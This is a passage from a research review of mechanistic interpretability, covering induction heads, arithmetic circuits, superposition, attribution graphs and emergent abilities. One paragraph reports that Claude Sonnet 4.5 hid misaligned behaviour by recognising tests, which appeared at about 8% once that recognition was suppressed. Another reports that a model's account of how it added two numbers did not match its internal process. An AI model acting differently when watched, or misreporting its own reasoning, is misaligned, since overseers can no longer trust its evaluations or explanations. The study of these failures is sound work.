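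The result was different for the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two measures therefore depend on different heads, and much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from calling both "in-context learning".

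The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on few-shot prompts, and chose induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used to choose them, which reduces the bias. But a head chosen for improving answers on some few-shot tasks is still more likely to matter on others than one chosen for its attention pattern.

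Removing a group of heads can also give misleading results. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether their sum is more than 7. Some of the candidate function-vector heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing either group considerably changed the model's preference for the right label, but removing both barely changed it. A group of heads with almost no total effect may therefore contain heads with large, opposite effects. Nobody has shown that this happened with Yin and Steinhardt's induction heads, but their group ablations cannot rule it out.

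How much a model relies on each kind of head also depends on its architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied similar ablations to models that gain layers during training and models that reuse the same layers. Removing many induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score more in these models than in an ordinary one.

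### From induction heads to function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads as seven Pythia models trained. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

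Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, with models learning the simpler mechanism first and then partly replacing it. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, which fits this idea. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the evidence is only observational. They propose removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads still develop.

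### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a closely related experiment using HAPAX, a training method that removes much of the reward for copying. If a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the context, the second token of the repeat stays in the input but does not count towards the loss.

Researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left 31.7% of the tokens out of the loss. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated sequences of random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A third model left the same number of tokens out of the loss, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps it copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model, so training on fewer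 tokens does not alone explain the drop.

In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token that induction would copy. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and it developed gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the strongest induction-like attention, six made the correct token less likely.

Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as a country's capital or the past tense of a verb. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear in the examples by chance. For instance, the film review to be classified and one of the example reviews may both be positive. They therefore ran a second test in which the right answer never appeared in the examples.

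| Average accuracy | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, right answer absent from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Four word tasks, such as plurals and past tenses | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Eight translation tasks | 4.3% | 6.1% |

The last two rows use standard examples, and excluding the right answer changes them by at most 0.1 points.

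The second row does not show that HAPAX makes a model better at abstraction. If all the example reviews are negative and the right answer is "positive", a model that tends to copy labels will usually answer "negative". The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, far below what guessing between two labels would give. The word and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because their answers rarely appear in the examples. The HAPAX model did better on both, so its weaker copying did not reduce its accuracy there. It did much worse when the answer was in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

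The experiment also helps explain the sudden gain that Olsson and colleagues measured. The ordinary model showed the usual jump in the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Şahin and colleagues used only texts in which copying could predict neither token, the jump disappeared and the two models had similar gaps. The jump therefore seems to come mainly from learning to copy repeated text. Copying is an important part of predicting ordinary documents, but it is a much narrower ability than what most people mean by in-context learning.

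### Possible replies

The HAPAX model's training did little to encourage copying, so the model may have developed ways of learning from examples that an ordinary model would not need. The experiment shows that few-shot learning can develop without strong copying, but it does not show which heads an ordinary model relies on. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are more direct evidence on that question.

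HAPAX did not remove all induction. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for few-shot tasks, so they don't require the usual burst of strong induction heads, but the weaker induction heads that remained may have been enough to get them started. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs that were only similar to earlier ones, such as the same word with and without a space in front. Copying then fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. Some form of induction may therefore be necessary, but the stricter version ignored more than half of all tokens and may have lost other useful training signals. The control with randomly ignored tokens matched only the milder version.

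The results also come from fairly small models with low accuracy on many of the tasks. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two more runs and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but abilities that appear only in larger models might develop differently.

Both studies arguably test a narrower idea than the one Olsson and colleagues had in mind. Their hypothesis includes "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar meanings and predict a related token instead of an exact copy. A head might do this on a few-shot prompt and still score too low on random tokens for Yin and Steinhardt to count it as an induction head. HAPAX likewise discourages exact copying much more than fuzzy matching. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by copying random tokens. If a head that fails this test can still count, the hypothesis needs a criterion they did not provide for distinguishing induction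 from other uses of context.

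## Small-network mechanisms in large language models

Induction heads soon turned up in a larger circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model finds the indirect object, "Mary", by discarding the name that occurs twice.

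"Interpretability in the Wild" traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before, partly with the help of previous-token heads and induction heads. Others carry this information to the last position, where it steers "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it. With all the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The result drew interest because GPT-2 small is an ordinary language model, not one trained for this task. But it covers only one kind of sentence, and it explains the attention heads but not the MLPs.

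Arithmetic is a better test of whether small-network findings carry over to large language models, because it relies heavily on MLPs and researchers know how small networks do a version of it.

### Waves in a fine-tuned GPT-2

The sine and cosine waves that small networks use for modular addition are not enough for ordinary addition. On a circle with 100 positions, 8 and 108 fall in the same place, so a model must also track how large the answer is. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found both kinds of information in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums of two numbers up to 260, it got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

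To see which answers each layer favoured, they passed its output directly through the unembedding. For 15 + 93, one MLP raised the logits of all even numbers, while most of the others favoured numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform separates the two effects. Slow waves, which take many numbers to repeat, indicate the rough size of the answer. Fast waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, indicate its remainder, and the wave with period 10 gives the last digit. Zhou and colleagues then removed one kind of wave at a time:

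| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

The fast waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on addition alone, it reached 94.44% accuracy, had no prominent fast waves and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% from scratch but 100% with the number embeddings of a pretrained model, and this held across five random seeds. Small networks trained on modular addition learn such waves without pretraining, probably because a rough estimate of size gets a network close to an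 ordinary sum but doesn't help it find a remainder.

Two larger models that had not been fine-tuned, GPT-J and Phi-2, showed similar waves when given four worked examples. Zhou and colleagues also report that every error they checked in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was a multiple of 10, and suggest that these models use waves too. This is weak evidence, since forgetting to carry a digit in ordinary addition produces the same kind of error.

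### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same structure in three models without any fine-tuning. The models added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with accuracies of 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers approximated the residual stream at a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

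where C is a fitted matrix. The list contains nine numbers: one that grows steadily with a, and two for each of four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The periods suit decimal notation, whereas the key frequencies in modular addition networks vary from one random start to the next.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a good fit alone does not show this. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, overwrote the residual stream at that number with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of the right answer to the original sum rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21 and the real activation raised it by 8.34. Nine directions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. The helix did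 worse than the nine directions on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than a helix.

In GPT-J, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

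Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this with the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the second step, where the models would have to use the angle-addition identities. A pizza-like calculation also ends with waves in a + b, and other methods could too. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied two of the same models, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, and concluded that none of them uses a single algorithm. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first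 number or to other patterns. Together these rules favour 158 over other answers, though no single rule identifies it.

Using patching, Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs that accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on the four basic operations. In the middle and late MLPs, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for these operations. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. An overlap of just over 60% between the prompts that activated a neuron and the prompts the rule covered counted as a match, so matches could be loose.

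Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Several rules support each answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

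Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the rules accumulated gradually. But they chose step 23,000 of 143,000 as their first checkpoint because the model was already good at arithmetic by then, so the study cannot show whether the ability first appeared suddenly.

### Superposition

Nikankin and colleagues could give neurons simple descriptions partly because they looked only at arithmetic. On ordinary text, a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so it must spread them over shared neurons.

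Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a network that compresses a list of features, x, into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In the simplest case, the network has to pass two features through one number. It can store the difference x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, it stores 0.8. If only x₂ is present, the stored number is negative. In both cases, ReLU lets the network restore both values exactly. It fails only when both features are present. For example, it stores 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.2, which it restores as 0.2 and 0.

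Sharing one number between two features is worthwhile only if the features are rare enough. If each is present in 10% of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, sharing gives an average squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other. If each is present in 80% of inputs, sharing gives 0.213 and storing one feature gives 0.107. Sharing has the lower error until each feature is present in about 57% of inputs.

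Trained networks also switched abruptly. A network that had to pass five features through two numbers stored only two of the features when all five were always present. It stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Within a single training run, the loss also dropped suddenly as features moved from one geometric arrangement to another.

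This helps explain why the modular addition networks were so readable. They needed only a handful of waves, used all of them on every input, and had hundreds of neurons available. A language model has to represent a vast number of things, most of them absent from any given text, and these conditions favour superposition.

### Attribution graphs

To deal with superposition, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in 2024, they used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate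 it and the tokens it makes more likely.

They then build an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. Run the model and record its attention patterns and active features.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The replacement now gives exactly the model's own output on this prompt.
3. Calculate the link from each feature to each later one, which is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links.
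4. Remove the weak links and features. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. Suppress or strengthen features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Steps 2 and 3 extend path expansion, which worked for attention-only models, to models with MLPs. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin", and a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

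Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small part of what the model does. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with features, without any corrections, preserved the most likely next token in only half of the cases tested, which excluded tokens the model found easy. The corrections in step 2 make the replacement's output match the model's on the original prompt, but they do not guarantee that both reach the answer in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement and the model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that.

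Because attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head. On this example, the method reveals less about Claude 3.5 Haiku than reading the weights revealed about a two-layer model in 2021.

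### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Attribution graphs work better on arithmetic. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths that work at different levels of precision. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5, and the two results together give 95.

The features that combine the two inputs work like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. Before the nonlinear function, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. For any such feature,

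input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model must first detect particular combinations of inputs, and can then group those that share an answer.

Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for 9 did not fit this pattern. The model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

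The same features also work outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When they swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match the process in the graph.

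### Where the accounts conflict

Despite their contrasting titles, these studies all found that the models represent both the answer's rough size and its remainders. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and a feature for "ends in 5" marks one point on a circle with period 10. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics therefore match how a neuron would behave if it took a helix as input and fired above a threshold. Their ablations don't rule out this explanation, because removing such neurons would also mainly affect the prompts that activate them.

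Waves do not naturally describe every feature, such as those Ameisen and colleagues found for numbers that begin with 9 or 95. They prefer the term "graph of heuristics", since the simple rules feed into more precise ones in an orderly way. This seems the best description so far, because it includes the organisation that "bag" leaves out without assuming that the model uses trigonometric identities that nobody has located.

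The studies conflict over which layers perform the addition. Zhou and colleagues attribute the calculation of remainders mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J attention mostly moves the numbers and the MLPs combine them. Fine-tuning could explain the difference, or the models themselves may differ. The evidence is limited to models that read a number such as 95 as a single token. A model that reads each digit separately needs further steps to combine the digits, and may add in another way.

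Some of what researchers learned from modular addition has therefore carried over to large language models: periodic representations, separate calculations that reinforce the right answer, and the use of Fourier transforms to find them. But the explanations of the larger models are less complete. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their network's neurons with formulas and leave the loss almost unchanged. In GPT-J, similarly replacing the inputs of the most important neurons kept only about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

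### Training models to be readable

An alternative is to train the model to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing its ability to do the task.

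One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall loss.

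This is much closer to the standard of the small-network studies, but the models are small too. Sparser weights made them easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also take far more computation to train than ordinary ones of similar ability. Early results suggest that a sparse model could help explain an existing ordinary one, but the method has yet to produce a readable model comparable in ability to those in use.

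### Is full reverse engineering worth pursuing?

Neel Nanda, who led the original study of modular addition, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he no longer hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer large models. In December, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up that aim in favour of "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

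The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, mainly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a circuit for this, and Nanda stresses that the simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

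The team also cites its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, networks that break one layer's activations into features. It spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little about whether they were useful. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and a test on a proxy task showed that this was largely wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still accepts that full reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment. It argues that more researchers should take the pragmatic route at the margin, without calling for ambitious work to stop.

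One commenter on the post objected that major discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes proxy tasks more sharply, arguing that they make interpretability methods compete with methods that take less work because they ignore a model's internals. The methods that remain in use are then the ones that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding.

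The case for full reverse engineering is strongest when the aim is to show that a model is safe, though that doesn't mean it is possible. Finding one hidden problem takes only partial understanding, as the Sonnet example shows, but ruling out hidden problems takes much more. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that finding nothing wrong in their graphs would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

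The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026. In their November survey, Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions. Ambitious work also continued that year. For example, *Interactions between crosscoder features* attempted to automate proofs about language models.

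## Sudden jumps in large models

Researchers can look for the causes of a jump in a large model without fully understanding how the model works. In small networks, a jump can come from parts that are useless until they work together, or from a general circuit that takes over from memorised answers. In large models, the test itself may also create the jump.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

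In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later succeeded. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a list of 137 such abilities. They were worrying because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models, and a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

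Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
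|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets exaggerate this jump, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they still counted only fully correct answers but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They acknowledge that errors are not independent, but accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

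They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other marks a multiple-choice answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability, so with two options, a shift in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from zero to one. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under the second rule, but these disappeared when the researchers based the score directly on the probabilities.

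Wei and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw cross-entropy loss improve in small models whose scores were still close to random. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it doesn't let anyone predict the model size at which the score will rise.

The objection is convincing for arithmetic, but the jump still matters to someone who needs all ten tokens to be right, because they will find the model useless at one size and useful at another. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models can never have them.

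### Jumps that remain under other scores

The choice of scoring rule cannot explain a jump in the loss itself, because the loss falls with every small gain in the probability of the right token. Examples of such jumps include the bump in the loss when induction heads form and the fall in test loss during grokking.

Some jumps on multiple-choice tests also remain when performance is scored with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during pretraining on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese. It used two such measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones. Like accuracy, both began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This conflicts with the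 LaMDA result, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

Chance can also produce a jump between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models of the same size from different random starts and found that performance could split into two groups, depending on whether a model had made the breakthrough. Suppose every run ends at either 25% or 90% accuracy, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 40% to 70% over three model sizes. Average accuracy then rises from 31.5% to 51% to 70.5%. But someone who trains one model of each size sees only 25% or 90%, and will probably report a jump. Zhao and colleagues saw such splits under continuous loss measures too, so chance is a separate explanation from the scoring rule.

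A single model can learn abruptly even when the average is smooth. Baherwani and colleagues saw abrupt gains at random times, when a run learned the attention patterns the task required. A run that learns them late may therefore still lack the ability when training stops. This is the closest link between jumps across model sizes and the mechanisms found in small networks. How much the timing varies in general is less clear. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues that compared training runs and found that most abilities emerged at similar stages, with only some runs differing substantially.

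### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Models may learn in jumps even though their overall loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the loss averages over a huge number of small jumps. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

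They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to

k^(−(α+1))

for some positive α. A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on the tokens that need the others. Adding up the shares of all the missing quanta gives

loss above the minimum ∝ n^(−α)

which is a smooth curve of the kind that researchers observe when they train larger models or train for longer.

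To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 versions of the sparse parity task in one dataset. Each input begins with a marker for the version, followed by 100 bits, and the answer depends on three of those bits. With α = 0.4, the most common version appeared about 25 times as often as the tenth most common. Networks with one hidden layer learned each version abruptly after a plateau, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss fell smoothly and roughly followed the predicted power law. With this α, doubling the number of versions a network has learned lowers the remaining loss by about 24%.

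The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they suggest is because each of those tokens depends on several quanta. That may be true, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small quanta can reproduce any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler description, and that the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run of each size.

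Later work makes it less likely that abrupt changes during training are noise. According to Barez and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked one million held-out tokens through five pretraining runs and found that the loss on some tokens changed suddenly at consistent points across the runs.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the smallest Pythia model's weights. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so this agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

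A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence for or against jumps in individual abilities, so the jumps that researchers can see directly matter more.

### Syntax in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a jump large enough to appear in the overall loss. They trained BERT, an early 12-layer language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In runs from three random initializations, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

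In this window, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words. For example, when the model predicts "nests" in a sentence where a bird builds ugly nests, one head might attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues measured this by using the attention patterns to guess which word each word depends on, then comparing the guesses with annotated newspaper sentences. Shortly afterwards, in the same window, accuracy jumped on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. The jumps also appeared under continuous measures.

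To test whether the attention pattern was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention to grammatical neighbours. With the penalty in place throughout training, neither change clearly appeared and the model ended up worse. This is stronger evidence than removing heads from a finished model provides, because it tests what the model needs to learn. However, the penalty also discourages heads from attending to some of the most informative words in a sentence, and some of the damage may come from that loss of information.

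The pattern also seems to compete with another useful strategy. Models trained under the penalty improved suddenly at around step 6,000, apparently by learning that other strategy. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model was better than an ordinary one at step 100,000, although the advantage faded with longer training. Keeping the penalty after the other strategy appeared harmed the model. Rewarding the pattern from the start helped early on but led to a worse model later. Edelman and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their Markov chain networks, where an easy early solution delayed a better one.

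In BERT, as with induction heads, an internal structure forms first and an ability that depends on it appears later. The evidence does not identify an algorithm, because nobody has shown how the heads' output leads to the right grammatical judgement or which parts had to be in place before the heads could form.

### Grokking in pretraining

The jump in BERT is not grokking, because the model had not fitted its training data beforehand. Grokking is hard to define for most language models because they train on the bulk of their text only once. Each new batch is effectively a test on unseen text, so there is no stage at which the model fits its training data but fails on other text.

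Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, adapted the definition and examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low, and measured generalisation by accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it because the untuned model cannot follow instructions well.

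Li and colleagues did not find grokking across the whole model. They therefore grouped training texts by when the model memorised them, grouped benchmark questions by when the answers became consistently correct, and paired groups with similar content. In the mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose sharply some time after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model memorised later. They call this "local grokking".

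The method produces much of the sharpness. If a model starts to answer a question consistently correctly at one checkpoint, it must have got it wrong at the checkpoint before. Accuracy on a group of questions chosen because they share that checkpoint will therefore jump from 0% to 100% there, even if accuracy on the full benchmark rises gradually. The word "memorised" is also misleading. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a text can settle before the model has seen that text, a result that earlier studies would have counted as generalisation.

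Li and colleagues also measured how OLMoE processes text internally. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, but uses only a few for each token. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model increasingly sent different texts through similar sequences of experts, and its choices became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both trends correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy. They suggest that a model can keep reorganising after its loss stops falling, as small networks do before they grok. But almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy across ten checkpoints of one run, and Li and colleagues did not intervene to test whether the connection was causal.

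Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for early jumps in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters. It learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time from a text of about 1.1 million characters. They generated text at intervals during training and checked which words appeared in the original. About 40% of the way through training, the number of different non-words peaked and then collapsed, while the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. For example, "y" gave way to "yo" and then "you". The same pattern appeared in all five runs, but there was nothing unusual in the loss.

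Hong and Hong's several continuous measures all depend on sorting the output into correct and incorrect words, so their agreement does not rule out a scoring artefact, although Hong and Hong argue that it does. A word counts as correct only if every letter fits, so steady progress at predicting letters can produce a sudden rise in correct words, much as in the ten-token example.

Neither study meets the usual definition of grokking. The OLMoE study has no separate stage in which the model memorises its training text, and the Shakespeare study does not test whether the model improves on new examples later than on training examples. Barez and colleagues note that grokking experiments in the wider literature differ from pretraining in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative results carry over. Grokking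 may still be possible for material that recurs often enough to be memorised, such as well-known facts.

### Reasoning from two facts

The best-known grokking experiments beyond arithmetic also use facts. Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To say when Barack's wife was born without writing out any steps, it has to find Michelle, the bridge between the two facts, and then look up her birth year.

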